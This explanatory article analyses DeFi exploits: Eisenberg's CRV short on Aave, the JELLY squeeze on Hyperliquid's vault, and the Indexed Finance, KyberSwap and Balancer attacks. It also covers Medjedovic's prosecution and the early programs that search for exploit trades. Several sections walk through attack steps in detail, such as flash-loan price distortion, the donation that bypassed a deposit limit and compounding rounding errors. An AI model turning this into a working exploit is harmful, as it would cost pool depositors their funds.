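The faulty signature looks more like a lie to a machine than anything Eisenberg did, but the judge found that it could not support a conviction either. According to BTC-Echo, she reasoned that the relay had never checked the faulty fields, so the false information did not affect what the relay did. Oddly, this reasoning may make a program that fails to check what users send it harder to deceive, in the legal sense, than one that does check, because it would have acted the same way whatever they sent.

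Judge Clarke ruled only on the charges in front of her, and found that the brothers might have frustrated the "spirit" of MEV-Boost without defrauding anyone. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that she took no position on whether they had behaved morally or had committed crimes that prosecutors did not charge. The indictment alleged that the brothers moved the money through several wallets and searched online for ways to launder cryptocurrency. In other cases, prosecutors have used charges that do not depend on a false statement. They accused Andean Medjedovic, for example, of computer hacking as well as wire fraud.

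The government is much less able to challenge this ruling than the one in Eisenberg's case. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial for the same crime. Even if the Second Circuit reverses the decision that Judge Clarke relied on, the brothers' acquittal should stand.

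## Trades that failed because others responded: Aave in 2022 and Hyperliquid in 2025

Six weeks after the Mango trade, and five weeks before his arrest, Eisenberg tried to profit from moving the price of another token on the lending platform Aave. He put up about 63 million USDC as collateral and lost all of it. In March 2025 a trader on Hyperliquid, an exchange for perpetual futures, tried something much closer to the Mango trade, and the people running the exchange chose a settlement price that wiped out the gain. Both traders moved the price, but their plans failed because other people had the time and means to respond.

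### The CRV short

On Aave, Eisenberg shorted CRV, the token of Curve, an exchange that runs on Ethereum. He borrowed CRV and sold it, as traders do when they hope to buy a token back for less before returning it. If the price rises instead, the loan costs more to repay, with no upper limit.

Eisenberg had talked publicly about attacking Aave the month before. *Short Squeeze in DeFi Lending Market* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) describes his idea. An attacker would borrow a small token called REN with one account, use it as collateral in a second, and then buy REN on outside exchanges to raise its price, so that the second account could borrow more than the scheme had cost. Aave froze REN lending soon afterwards. Heimbach and colleagues suspect that Eisenberg's comments prompted this. Gauntlet, a firm that managed risk for Aave, attributes the freeze in its post-mortem, *Q4-2022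 Risk-Off Measures*, to a threat from someone who had attacked the exchange FTX and held assets related to REN.

Gauntlet proposed the REN freeze on 12 November 2022. Eisenberg deposited 38.9 million USDC on Aave on 13 November and began borrowing CRV on 14 November. Heimbach and colleagues found that he sold the first 2.2 million tokens through an on-chain trading service, then sent 71.6 million to the centralized exchange OKX, most of them on 22 November. They think he chose OKX because Aave's oracle, Chainlink, took its prices from centralized exchanges, and because he would get a better price for his tokens in a deeper market.

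CRV suited the plan because Aave held so much of it. By their count, users had deposited more than 30% of CRV's market value there, and more than 15% was still available to borrow on 1 November. Few other tokens offered a borrower enough supply to move the market. The interest rate rose to nearly 307% a year once he had emptied the pool, but that was only about 0.8% a day.

Sources disagree about the size of the loan. Heimbach and colleagues count 77 million CRV borrowed in November, while Llama and Gauntlet's *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH* (2022) puts the short at about 92 million at its peak, worth roughly $60 million. The larger figure fits the later events better. According to Blockworks' *Feature or Flaw?*, liquidation began once the debt exceeded 88% of the USDC collateral. With 63 million USDC as collateral, a debt of 92 million CRV reached that threshold at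 a price of about $0.60. A debt of 77 million would not have reached it until $0.72, well above the price at which liquidations began.

### What he was after

According to the popular theory, Eisenberg was trying to force the liquidation of Michael Egorov, Curve's founder, who had borrowed on Aave against a deposit of CRV. Gauntlet counted 174 million CRV in his account, or 27% of the circulating supply. If the price fell far enough, liquidators would seize and sell his tokens, pushing the price down further and letting Eisenberg buy back CRV cheaply. Eisenberg hinted at this plan.

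Heimbach and colleagues call it fanciful. Egorov's health factor, Aave's measure of how far a loan is from liquidation, stayed around 1.5 or higher, so CRV would have had to fall by about another third before anyone could liquidate his collateral. He could also add more collateral, and anyone could have seen that he often did. On 11 November, Gauntlet's *[ARC] Market Downturn* (2022) had reported that frequent changes to the same account's deposits kept its borrowing between 50% and 59% of what Aave allowed as CRV lost 42% of its value.

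A second theory is that the trade targeted Aave rather than Egorov. If the sales pushed CRV low enough, Eisenberg's debt would shrink at the oracle's price, and he could withdraw most of his USDC, or borrow against it, and never return the CRV. In *Discussion*, a thread on Aave's forum about its riskier tokens, one commenter insisted this was the real plan, claimed to have reported the weakness to Aave beforehand, and estimated that $20 million to $40 million was at risk.

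Under the second theory, Eisenberg could profit only if CRV fell more than 15% below his average selling price and stayed there until he had taken the money out, because Aave let users borrow up to 85% of the value of their USDC. Suppose he sold 92 million CRV at an average price of $0.50 and received $46 million. At the day's low of $0.41, the debt would have been worth $37.7 million, so he would have had to leave $44.4 million of collateral behind, for a gain of only $1.6 million. At $0.30, the gain would have been about $13.5 million.

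He did not complete his plan, whatever it was, and took nothing out. He deposited 38.9 million USDC on 13 November and about 24 million more on 22 November, and liquidators later seized all of it, about 63 million.

### The squeeze

Gauntlet's timeline and The Block's same-day report, *Curve token jumps 50% amid squeeze on big short position* (2022), show how little time he had on 22 November.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
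|---|---|
| 08:12 | Eisenberg starts adding about 24 million USDC and borrows 55 million more CRV |
| 10:35 | CRV reaches its low of $0.4096 |
| 11:00 | CRV begins to recover, helped by Curve's release of a white paper on its planned stablecoin |
| 13:31 | First liquidation of his loan |
| 16:49 | The Block reports CRV at $0.60 and notes that more collateral would still save the loan |
| 17:37 | Gauntlet proposes a temporary freeze on 17 tokens |

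The price began to recover less than half an hour after reaching its low. EigenPhi's *Cleaning Up of the Battlefield of Avi and Curve* (2023) reports that Egorov had responded by depositing 20 million more CRV, and concludes that Eisenberg underestimated how much CRV the founder held. Curve's white paper gave other people a reason to buy. The short was also public, so anyone could look up the debt and work out the price at which liquidation would start.

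Liquidation then pushed up the price of CRV, because liquidators had to repay CRV to Aave to collect Eisenberg's USDC, and many had to buy it first. EigenPhi counted 21 liquidators and more than 300 transactions. About 12% of them used flash loans, which in this case helped Aave get its money back. The largest liquidator repaid $22.4 million of the debt and received $23.1 million in USDC.

This is a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces purchases to cover a short position and those purchases raise the price again. CRV climbed about 75% from its low. The liquidators had a narrow price range, since a loan that could be liquidated at $0.60 was worth more than its collateral at about $0.68. Heimbach and colleagues found that the price crossed most of that range within minutes between 5 and 6 pm.

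The calculation failed because it relied on CRV holders to sell. On Mango, Eisenberg had needed a false price for about 20 minutes and had withdrawn money while it lasted. On Aave, he needed CRV's price to keep falling, and the people who stood to lose the most had a lot of money and several hours to respond.

### His loss and Aave's

Llama and Gauntlet put Eisenberg's loss at about $10 million, which looks low. He gave up 63 million USDC, so to lose only $10 million he would have had to sell 92 million CRV for $53 million, or $0.58 each. But CRV was at $0.53 and falling on the morning he sold most of it. At an average of $0.50, he would have lost about $17 million. Only OKX can see what he did with the tokens on its exchange, and he may have bought some back or held other bets on the price.

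Aave was left with about 2.65 million CRV in unpaid debt, or 3% of the loan. Heimbach and colleagues calculate that this quadrupled the platform's total bad debt. Because the debt was in CRV, its dollar value changed with the token's price. It was about $1.6 million the day after the trade, nearly $1.9 million when CRV reached $0.71, and $1.76 million when MatthewGraham and Dydymoon (2022), in *[ARFC] Repay Excess CRV Debt on Ethereum v2*, proposed paying it off in December. Their plan drew on Aave's treasury and about $300,000 from a fund that Gauntlet had set aside for such losses. One forum user objected that Egorov supplied 86% of the CRV in the pool and could easily absorb the loss himself. If that share is right, most of the CRV that Eisenberg was selling came from Egorov. Aave cleared the debt in January 2023, according to CoinDesk's *DeFi Protocol Aave Clears Bad CRV Token Debt from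 Exploit Attempt* (2023).

Aave's own rules played almost no part in stopping the trade. Changing them required a vote of token holders, which took days, and Eisenberg did most of his borrowing in one morning. Aave's next version allowed limits on how much of a token users could borrow. It also let token holders appoint a risk manager who could change settings without a vote, which Heimbach and colleagues consider a sacrifice of decentralization. In their view, large lenders must either offer fewer tokens or trust somebody to step in.

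### How JELLY reached Hyperliquid's vault

Hyperliquid already had people who could step in. It runs an order book for perpetual futures on its own blockchain, with its own validators. Users can also deposit money in a shared vault, the Hyperliquidity Provider (HLP), which trades on the exchange and shares its profits and losses among depositors.

The vault also takes over positions that the exchange cannot close. When a trader's account falls below the required minimum, Hyperliquid first tries to close the position by placing orders in the order book (thogiti, 2025). If the account drops below two thirds of the minimum, the vault takes over the position, according to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*. The last resort is auto-deleveraging, which at Hyperliquid closes the most profitable positions on the winning side first. According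 to OAK Research, Hyperliquid had never used it before JELLY.

Two weeks earlier, a trader had profited from the vault's role of taking over liquidated positions. DL News' *Hyperliquid denies hack after mysterious trader nets $1.8m on Ethereum position* reports that the trader built a $340 million bet on ether and was about $8 million ahead. Selling the position in the market would have pushed the price down and used up much of the gain. The trader instead withdrew collateral until the exchange liquidated the position, and the vault took it over at $1,915 per ether. The trader kept about $1.8 million, while the vault bore the price impact and lost around $4 million selling the position. Hyperliquid denied that this was a hack or an exploit.

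On 26 March 2025 someone applied the idea to JELLY, a Solana token with a total value of about $20 million. Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025) traces three accounts with deposits of $7.17 million. As on Mango, the trader held both sides of the bet, with one account short $4.1 million of JELLY and the other two long $2.15 million and $1.9 million.

The trader then bought JELLY on other exchanges, where small purchases moved the price a lot. The short account ran out of collateral, and the vault inherited its position. From then on, the trader's long accounts gained at the expense of the vault's depositors. On Mango, the losing account could not pay, so Eisenberg had to take his profit as loans. Hyperliquid had fixed that weakness by using a vault worth about $230 million to cover the losing side, which made the trade attractive.

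FXStreet (2025) reports that the vault's short position was 392 million JELLY and that it eventually closed at $0.0095 for a profit of $703,000. The vault must therefore have taken over the short at an average of about $0.0113. Each one-cent rise in JELLY's price cost it $3.9 million.

| Price of JELLY | Vault's gain or loss on 392 million tokens |
|---|---|
| $0.0095 (price at which the short was opened) | +$0.7 million |
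| $0.0113 (takeover) | 0 |
| $0.0376 (last price before the settlement) | −$10.3 million |
| About $0.046 | −$13.5 million |
| About $0.60 | −$230 million |

CoinDesk's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025) reports a loss of up to $13.5 million for the vault. It gives the oracle price as $0.50, which must be an error for $0.05, because at $0.50 the vault would have lost more than $190 million. Rekt's *Hyperliquidate II* reports that the price rose 429% within an hour, and a rise of that size from $0.0095 also gives about $0.05.

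Like Mango's liquidators, the vault could not close so large a short without raising the price further. Other traders were also buying in the hope of a squeeze, and meanwhile the exchanges Binance and OKX announced their own JELLY futures. Binance's announcement sent the token's price up 560%, according to CoinDesk.

### A settlement price from before the trade

Hyperliquid's validators then voted to delist the contract, and the exchange closed every position at $0.0095, the short's opening price. The vault's paper loss of more than $10 million became a gain of $703,000, and the gains on the long accounts disappeared.

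Arkham found that the trader had withdrawn about $6.26 million of the $7.17 million deposited, with $900,000 still in the two long accounts. The trader lost about $0.9 million if the remaining money stayed out of reach, and almost nothing otherwise. These figures leave out the JELLY the trader had bought elsewhere. The blockchain tracker Lookonchain valued the trader's holdings at $4.85 million, but nobody has documented what they sold for.

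The trader predicted the market correctly, and the vault followed its rules, but the trader wrongly expected the exchange to pay out at the market price.

Critics focused on who had made that decision. Blockworks' *A perp too far* reports that five validators belonging to the Hyper Foundation, the organization behind the exchange, held more than half of the voting stake. The article uses the phrase "validator put", coined by the investment firm Galois Capital, for an unwritten promise to rescue the vault whenever its losses grow too large. Such a promise helps the vault's depositors and hurts traders betting against it, who cannot know in advance when the rule will change. According to BeInCrypto, the investigator ZachXBT complained that Hyperliquid had claimed to be too decentralized to act against stolen funds, then acted within hours when its own vault was in danger. Corey Hoffstein, who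 runs Newfound Research, questioned whether the settlement was legal.

Hyperliquid replied that the validators had seen evidence of suspicious trading and had voted, and it promised compensation. Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* reports that the foundation refunded everyone who had been long at the settlement as if the price had been $0.037555, except for accounts it had flagged. That answers the complaint that innocent traders paid for the rescue. But delisting the token was a separate decision from choosing its final price, and the price determined who bore the loss. If Hyperliquid had delisted JELLY at the last market price, the vault's depositors would have paid the trader.

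The exchange also capped the part of the vault that takes over failed positions and limited the total size of positions in each token based on the token's market value. Auto-deleveraging would now start once that part of the vault had lost a set amount. In the JELLY trade, this would have closed the most profitable long positions first, probably including the trader's own. Hyperliquid also moved delisting votes onto its blockchain. CryptoRank reports that Hyperliquid planned to demonstrate the new procedure on 29 March with a token called MYRO, using the votes of four of the foundation's own validators, which did little to answer the critics.

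Opinion has since softened. Fortune (2026) judged Hyperliquid mostly true to its claims of decentralization, but noted complaints that it had too few validators. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on how exchanges share out such losses, argues that exchanges should centralize some operations because a fully decentralized one could hardly respond to an emergency.

### Later attempts

The new rules did not end the attacks on the vault. In November 2025 someone withdrew $3 million from OKX, spread it over 19 accounts and built a long position of about $30 million in the token POPCAT, according to ForkLog. The trader supported the price with buy orders worth about $20 million and then removed them. The price fell, and Hyperliquid liquidated the whole position within seconds. The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault* puts the trader's loss at $3 million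 and the vault's at $4.9 million. Hyperliquid's staff closed the position by hand. An analyst who followed the accounts thought the trader aimed to hurt the exchange.

A trader did nearly the same with Fartcoin in April 2026, using four accounts to go long on about $15 million and letting the exchange liquidate the positions at a loss of about $3 million, according to CryptoPotato's *Fartcoin Manipulation Attempt Backfires with $3M Liquidation*. This time auto-deleveraging did start and closed the positions of traders who had bet on a fall, but the vault still lost about $1.5 million. The security firm PeckShield suspects that the trader made more than $3 million on opposite bets at other exchanges, which would make the loss on Hyperliquid a cost of the trade. Such bets would also explain the POPCAT trade, but nobody has published records of them in either case.

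The vault can afford such losses because it also earns money from ordinary liquidations. CoinGecko found that the vault's total profit since launch had never turned negative, and that it brought in about $41.5 million during the October 2025 market crash alone.

Papertrade, a newer exchange that opened on 10 October 2026, takes its prices from Hyperliquid and lets customers bet up to 1,000 times their deposit. At that ratio, a price move of 0.1% doubles the deposit or wipes it out. The Block's *Trader nets $1.28 million on new 1,000x exchange Papertrade* (2026) describes how one trader, within hours of the launch, opened positions there and then bought or sold thousands of ether on Hyperliquid. One purchase of about 6,060 ETH raised the price by 0.12%, more than enough to double a deposit at the maximum ratio. The trades on Hyperliquid cost about $52,000 in fees, and the trader withdrew $1.28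 million more from Papertrade than they had deposited.

For their last bets, the trader opened short positions worth $297 million and sold ether to push the price down. But the positions stayed open for more than three hours, until the price recovered and Papertrade liquidated them for a loss of $450,000. One observer speculated that Papertrade had blocked the trader from closing them. Papertrade said it had set its limits too loosely for the launch and was tightening them. It also claimed the trader had since lost almost all the gains back to its pool through new accounts. The Block could not verify this claim.

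## Exploits of pool arithmetic: Indexed Finance, KyberSwap and Balancer

The attackers of Indexed Finance in October 2021, KyberSwap in November 2023 and Balancer in November 2025 each profited from an error in how a pool calculated its own value or depth. They carried out the main part of each attack inside atomic transactions, so nobody had time to respond. The losses were about $16 million, $48 million and $128 million.

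Indexed Finance lost money because its formula misvalued a pool once someone had distorted the pool's balances. More precise arithmetic would not have helped. KyberSwap and Balancer lost money to rounding. Smart contracts on Ethereum calculate in whole numbers, so they must round up or down when a division leaves a remainder. The error is less than one unit, but it can matter if an attacker arranges the right conditions.

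### How Indexed Finance valued its pools

Indexed Finance sold shares in baskets of tokens, much as an index fund does with stocks. One pool, DEFI5, was meant to hold the five leading tokens of DeFi projects, and another, CC10, was meant to hold ten large tokens on Ethereum. Each pool also traded its tokens with the public. Every token had a weight, its target share of the pool's value. If the pool held too little of a token, the token's price in the pool rose until traders sold the pool more of it.

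The contract needed a pool's total value when it admitted a new token. Looking up every token's price would have cost more in transaction fees, so the contract extrapolated the total from one token. rekt.news' *Indexed Finance* gives the formula as that token's balance times the total weight, divided by the token's own weight. If the pool held 100 UNI, the token of the exchange Uniswap, and UNI had a quarter of the total weight, the contract valued the pool at 400 UNI.

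This is correct as long as UNI costs the same in the pool as it does elsewhere. Arbitrage usually keeps the two prices close, but it cannot do so during an atomic transaction.

The error can be large. Suppose a simplified pool holds 100 UNI and 100 units of another token, with equal weights and every token worth $1. Under the constant-product rule, a trader who trades 900 of the other token gets 90 UNI. The pool now holds 10 UNI and 1,000 of the other token, worth $1,010 in total, but the formula doubles the value of the 10 UNI and values the pool at $20.

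The trader has paid $900 for tokens worth $90 and so has lost $810, but that money is still in the pool, and pool shares are now very cheap. Suppose the trader deposits a new token, receives shares in proportion to the estimated value of $20, and redeems them for the same fraction of everything in the pool.

| Deposit of the new token | Fraction of the pool's shares received | What the shares pay out | Overall gain, after the $810 |
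|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 33% | $340 | −$480 |
| $90 | 82% | $900 | $0 |
| $200 | 91% | $1,100 | +$90 |
| $1,000 | 98% | $1,971 | +$161 |

The gain comes from the other investors, who had $200 in the pool at the start. A small deposit can't recover the cost of the distortion, so limiting deposits of a new token, as Indexed did, can protect the pool even though the formula is wrong.

### The trade of 14 October 2021

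BlockSec's *The Analysis of Indexed Finance Security Incident* (2021), by a blockchain security company, reconstructs the attack in nine steps. The dollar figures come from a Bloomberg feature, republished as NDTV's *The Math Prodigy Whose Hack Upended a Crypto Platform Won't Return Funds*. In outline, the attacker:

1. triggered the admission of a new token, Sushi, to the DEFI5 pool;
2. took a flash loan worth $157 million and spent $109 million of it on UNI worth $5.2 million, which pushed the pool's price for UNI to 860 times the market price;
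3. had the contract recalculate the minimum amount of Sushi the pool needed, which it set at 1% of the pool's estimated value;
4. bought pool shares with other borrowed tokens;
5. borrowed Sushi worth $2.4 million and gave it to the pool, asking for nothing in return;
6. cashed in the shares, which returned part of the gift, used Sushi to buy new shares far too cheaply, and cashed those in too.

After the UNI purchase, the contract's estimate of the pool's value was about 380 times too low. According to the feature, $3,200 worth of Sushi would then have bought shares worth $1,172,000. If $3,200 was the 1% minimum, the contract was valuing the pool at about $320,000 when the pool held around $117 million, most of it money the attacker had borrowed.

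The limit on deposits would have held the attacker to about 1.5% of the pool's value, too little to cover the cost of the trade. The attacker got around it by giving Sushi to the pool, because the limit applied to exchanges and the contract's developers had not planned for donations. The contract set Sushi's starting weight when the gift arrived, and the weight was very high because the gift was hundreds of times the minimum amount. From then on, the contract greatly overvalued any Sushi it received.

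This transaction made $11.9 million, and a similar one against CC10 brought the total to $16 million. BlockSec also found several failed attempts.

The attacker's decisive insight was economic. A price in a thin market was standing in for the value of a whole fund, the same weakness that had cost Harvest's investors $33 million a year earlier. Dillon Kellar, the programmer who co-founded Indexed, had noticed the weakness too, and knew that distorting the price of this one token might make the pool misprice others. He spent at least two weeks looking for a way to exploit it. He and two security researchers he paid found none, and he concluded that it was not a way to attack the platform. He had missed that his own contract let a gift bypass the limit.

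### The mathematician who said he had only traded

The trader was Andean Medjedovic, an 18-year-old from Hamilton, Ontario. He had finished high school at 14, earned a mathematics degree at the University of Waterloo in three years, and just completed a master's there with a thesis on random matrix theory. He had also won rewards in two online contests for finding security flaws in smart contracts. He told the Bloomberg reporter by email that he had spent hundreds of hours on the mathematics of automated pools and had written programs that made small arbitrage profits from them.

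He read about Indexed on a forum, studied its contract and noticed the mispricing. "At first, I didn't believe it," he said. He checked the calculation several times and spent a month writing the program. During that time he contacted Kellar and his colleague Laurence Day under another name, offering to build a trading bot for the platform. They say nothing they told him was important to the attack.

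Indexed's team identified the attacker partly through his contest winnings. They linked the attacking account to one that had collected a prize, and then to a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub with an email address from an Ontario school board. They offered him 10% of the money as a reward for returning the rest. He answered on Twitter: "You were out-traded. There is nothing you can do about that."

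In his emails he argued that he had not entered any system he was barred from or stolen anyone's keys. He said he had used the contract "according to its very own publicly available rules", and that the people who lost money had taken risky positions they did not understand. He also said he had taken a substantial risk himself, but a failed attack would have cost him only about $11,000 in transaction fees. Eisenberg, who made a similar argument about Mango, had risked millions of dollars.

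The claim about the losers is also weak, because they held shares in an index fund and did not agree to any trade that day. Stephen Aylward, a lawyer for Kellar and Day, argued that the UNI purchase was market manipulation because its only purpose was to make investors give up tokens on terms they would never have accepted. He compared the gift of Sushi to switching off a bank's security system and called it hacking under Canadian law. The gift is harder to defend as trading than the purchase, since its only use was to get around a limit.

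The largest investor, through a company called Cicada 137, had already sued in Ontario and obtained a court order freezing the tokens, but the court could not move them. When searchers reached the defendant's parents' house on 6 December 2021, he had left with his computers. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest after he failed to take part in the case.

### KyberSwap: the same liquidity counted twice

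KyberSwap was an exchange from Kyber, whose price service bZx had used. Late on 22 November 2023 (UTC), someone emptied many of its pools on several blockchains. BlockSec's *KyberSwap Incident* (2024) puts the loss at over $48 million, and CertiK's *KyberSwap Elastic* at about $47 million.

These pools let each liquidity provider choose a price range, as Uniswap v3 does. The contract keeps a running total of the liquidity available at the current price. It subtracts a provider's liquidity when the price leaves that provider's range and adds it back when the price returns. The total is correct only if the contract detects every time the price crosses the edge of a range.

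The attacker used a flash loan to push the price into a region where nobody had placed any liquidity, added a small amount in a range there, and then bought exactly enough to bring the price to the edge of that range. One part of the contract calculated that the trade had stopped just short of the boundary, so it did not subtract the liquidity. Another part calculated that the price had ended up just past the boundary. When the attacker traded back, the contract treated the price as entering the range and added liquidity that it had never subtracted. QuillAudits describes the result as the pool counting the original position twice.

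The two calculations disagreed because of rounding. KyberSwap added trading fees back into its pools as extra liquidity, and BlockSec found that the code for this rounded in the wrong direction. Another security firm, Halborn, reports in *Explained* that the attacker's trade got past the check by less than 0.00000000001%.

Counting liquidity twice benefits an attacker because a pool's payouts depend on its calculated liquidity. Suppose that, at the distorted price, the attacker pushes the price up through a range by paying 100 ETH for one token, which is worth 1 ETH elsewhere. Ignoring fees, selling the token back through the same range should return the 100 ETH. With the liquidity doubled, the attacker can sell two tokens over that range for 200 ETH. The second token costs 1 ETH elsewhere, and the additional 100 ETH comes out of other people's deposits, up to whatever the pool holds.

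Any trader could see that this last exchange is profitable. But no one could infer from economic theory that a pool's books would be wrong at one price and right at an almost identical one. The decisive insight was numerical, because someone had to follow the rounding through several calculations and work out a trade that ended at the price where the books were wrong. Security specialists had trouble finding the error even after the exploit. BlockSec's first analysis identified only the double counting, and on 5 December its *Yet Another Tragedy of Precision Loss* (2023) identified the loss of precision behind it.

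rekt.news' *KyberSwap* mentions an earlier near-miss involving a similar but simpler flaw, and speculates that it inspired the attacker to work on the exploit for more than six months.

### A demand for the whole company

The attacker left a public message after the theft: "Negotiations will start in a few hours when I am fully rested." KyberSwap offered a 10% reward for the return of the money, which the attacker refused. According to J5 (2025), a group of tax authorities from five countries, the attacker wanted control of the platform and the DAO that governed it, and would return about half of the money.

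US prosecutors say the attacker was Medjedovic. A grand jury in Brooklyn returned a sealed indictment against him on 30 December 2024, and the court unsealed it on 3 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Charged in $65M Cryptocurrency Hacking Schemes* announces five counts covering both exploits. The IRS's *Canadian national charged with stealing approximately $65 million in cryptocurrency* (2025) lists wire fraud, computer hacking, attempted extortion and money laundering among the charges. The Block's *Canadian charged with theft of $65 million worth of crypto* gives the alleged sums as $48.8 million from KyberSwap and $16.5 million from Indexed.

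The indictment, *United States of America against Andean Medjedovic* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that Medjedovic engaged in "deceptive trading" that he knew would make the contracts "falsely calculate key variables". That theory faces the same difficulty as in the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno cases, where judges looked for a false statement and found none. The hacking count avoids this difficulty, as does the extortion count, which rests on the demand made after the trade.

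The prosecution also has evidence about his attempts to move the money. J5 reports that a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, froze several of his transfers. He allegedly agreed to pay a software developer about $80,000 to release some $500,000 of the frozen money, but the developer was an undercover agent.

He has avoided trial so far. Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia, Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026), an investigation with the Canadian broadcaster CBC, follows his movements. Dutch prosecutors say he carried out the KyberSwap attack from a hotel in The Hague, where he had checked in on a false Slovak passport. They say he left the next morning, although he had paid for another month. They issued a European arrest warrant in December 2023, and Serbian police arrested him the following year.

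Medjedovic denied the accusations in the Belgrade court, saying he had been in the Netherlands as a tourist and had used false names because criminals target cryptocurrency traders. The court refused to extradite him, finding that the Dutch had not sufficiently proved he was the attacker and that the crimes carried too light a sentence in Serbia to justify extradition. He went free on 22 November 2024, after 105 days.

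In January 2025 US prosecutors believed that he was in Bosnia, where his parents have relatives. Bosnian police, working with Dutch prosecutors, later tried and failed to arrest him there. When the reporters asked for his side, he replied that his only defense was that he was a racist, and he did not repeat his earlier argument about public rules.

In February 2026 Medjedovic hired a Washington lobbying firm. JM Burkman & Associates (2026) registered him as a foreign client with the Justice Department, which is prosecuting him. Avaz's *Kanadski haker bh. korijena Međedović traži pomilovanje od Donalda Trampa* reports that he wants a pardon from President Trump and paid a $300,000 retainer. A partner at the firm said they had agreed that none of the money would be illegally obtained. One of the lobbyists told a CBC journalist that he did not know where Medjedovic was. Medjedovic appears to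 be still at large, and no court has tried the criminal charges.

It is unclear how much of the $65 million Medjedovic could spend. Kyle Armstrong, a former FBI agent at the tracing firm TRM Labs, told Detektor that few landlords or car dealers take cryptocurrency and that investigators are still following the funds. More than $6 million moved into a mixer while Medjedovic was in jail in Belgrade, which suggests that someone else had access to the money.

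### Balancer: an error "expected to be minimal"

Indexed had modeled its code on that of the exchange Balancer. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took $128.64 million from Balancer's pools on six blockchains in less than 30 minutes, according to Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*. BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including those at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and says that about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

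The attack hit Balancer's Composable Stable Pools. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* explains that these pools trade assets with stable exchange rates, such as two dollar stablecoins, or ether and a token representing deposited ether. The contract converts the amounts to a common scale before calculating a trade, then converts the result back.

A pool should always round in its own favor so that traders can't profit from rounding. Balancer's code could round either way when converting back, but it always rounded down in the first conversion. When a trader asked for a fixed amount of a token, the contract therefore treated the request as slightly smaller than it was and charged slightly too little.

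On ordinary trades the loss is far too small to exploit. It is a fraction of a wei, the smallest unit of ether, and one ETH is a billion billion wei. The developers knew about the error, and rekt.news' *Balancer* found a comment in the code describing it as "expected to be minimal".

The rounding error is no longer minimal when the amounts are tiny. If a trader asks for 9 wei of a token and the conversion rate is 1.1, the exact result is 9.9, but the contract records 9, an error of 9%. The attacker first reduced the pool's balances of some tokens to eight or nine wei, then made more than 65 very small successive trades. Because the errors compounded, 65 trades that each cut the contract's measure of the pool's value by 1% would have cut it by almost half.

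That measure also set the price of the pool's own shares. Once it had fallen far enough, the attacker could get shares for much less than they were worth and exchange them for the real tokens. The Indexed attacker profited in the same way, because that contract also undervalued the pool and sold its shares for too little.

Still, the key insight was numerical. Anyone who understands funds knows that underpriced shares are worth buying. The hard part was realizing that an error the developers had noted and dismissed would grow to several percent at nine units, and finding a series of trades that made it accumulate. With exact arithmetic, there would have been no error to exploit. The attack took eight times as much money as the one on Indexed but required no more knowledge of economics.

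### Why the audits missed it

Balancer had hired well-known auditors. Trail of Bits writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it reviewed this version of Balancer three times in 2021, and that the code in the first review, in April, did not contain the flaw. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, write that their reviews covered versions from before the flaw was introduced. Both firms have an interest in saying so, but anyone with the old code can check their claims.

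An audit covers one version of a program, and Balancer kept developing its pools. Rounding was a known danger. Trail of Bits found other rounding problems in April 2021 and added an appendix on rounding direction and loss of precision to its report. The comment in the code suggests that Balancer's developers later considered the same question and answered it for trades of normal size.

Trail of Bits had used Echidna to find those earlier problems. Echidna runs a contract on many generated inputs and reports any that break a stated rule. It can test balances of nine wei, which no honest user would create, but it catches the rounding error only if someone has written a rule that the error breaks and reruns the search after each change.

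## Programs and AI agents that search for exploits

The testing tool Echidna needs a separate rule for each contract, but researchers looking for economic exploits can use the same rule for every contract: the trader must end up with more money than they started with. Since 2020, they have built programs that search for such trades on private copies of a blockchain. The early programs used optimization and exhaustive search, while newer ones use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

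### Finding the best amounts

After reconstructing the two bZx attacks, Qin and colleagues calculated how much the attackers could have made with the same steps in the same order. They described each platform as a function that takes the current state (the trader's and platform's balances) and the amount the trader sends, and returns the new state. For a Uniswap pool, the function is the constant-product rule. Each function starts from the state the previous one produced, so the trader's final profit is a single formula in which only the amounts are unknown.

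The optimizer searches for the amounts that maximize this profit within the platforms' rules: no balance can fall below zero, a lender cannot lend more than it holds, and the trader must repay the flash loan. Over 1,000 runs, a standard optimization routine solved the first trade in an average of 6.1 milliseconds and the second in 12.9.

| Trade | Amounts the attacker used (ETH) | Amounts the optimizer chose (ETH) | Attacker's profit (ETH) | Optimizer's profit (ETH) |
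|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2020 | 5,500 to Compound, 1,300 to bZx | 2,470 to Compound, 1,456 to bZx | 1,194 | 2,779 |
| 18 February 2020 | 540 to Uniswap, 360 to the Kyber reserve, 3,518 to the Depot | 899 to Uniswap, 547 to the Kyber reserve, 3,518 to the Depot | 2,381 | 6,324 |

In the first trade, the smaller deposit on Compound is enough to borrow about 51 WBTC instead of 112, which is about the amount Varma had suggested. In the second trade, the attacker had already bought everything the Depot had, so the optimizer spends more on distorting the price. It pushes sUSD to nearly four times its market price, compared with about 2.5 times in the real attack.

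These profits were estimates because the formulas ignored fees and simplified how some contracts behave. Qin and colleagues then ran the trades on a private copy of Ethereum. For the first trade, they found by trial and error that bZx would accept a deposit of at most 1,344 ETH. With that limit, the attacker would have ended the flash loan transaction with 1,958 ETH instead of 71. Repaying Compound at the price the attacker actually paid for WBTC would have brought the total to about 2,430 ETH.

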